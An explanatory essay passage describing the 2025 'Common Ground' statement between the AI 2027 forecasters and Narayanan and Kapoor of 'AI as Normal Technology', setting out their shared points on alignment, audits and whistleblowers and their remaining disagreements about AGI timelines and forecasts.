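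### A joint statement on AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Another group of opponents tried to find a near-term crux and failed. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

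*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then listed 11 points on which both sides agreed. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. This was less demanding than Kahneman's method, because they ran no experiment and didn't specify results that would change their minds.

The two sides began by defining "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, because different meanings of the term had caused confusion. Both agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be normal at all. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore about whether and when such systems would arrive.

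They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid gain in AI capabilities would be dangerous. They supported independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. People can agree on these points without settling the probability of catastrophe. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study also considered their own estimates, though low, worryingly high.

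The remaining disagreements are about what limits AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't come from the laboratory alone because it needs a long process of real-world feedback. The *AI 2027* team expects rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. The team also expects other controls to fail as AI grows stronger, making alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* team's AI Futures Project, also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

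Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast correct. In Asterisk, the magazine that published the statement, both sides predicted that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. AI's mathematical results in 2026 already make the second prediction doubtful, although proofs need no laboratory work and may not be what they meant by science.

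The *AI 2027* team has since moved its forecasts much earlier, and now thinks there is a roughly even chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their 2025 view, the two sides have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the workshop. They could test it by agreeing now on which jobs AI would have to do, and how reliably, by the end of 2027.
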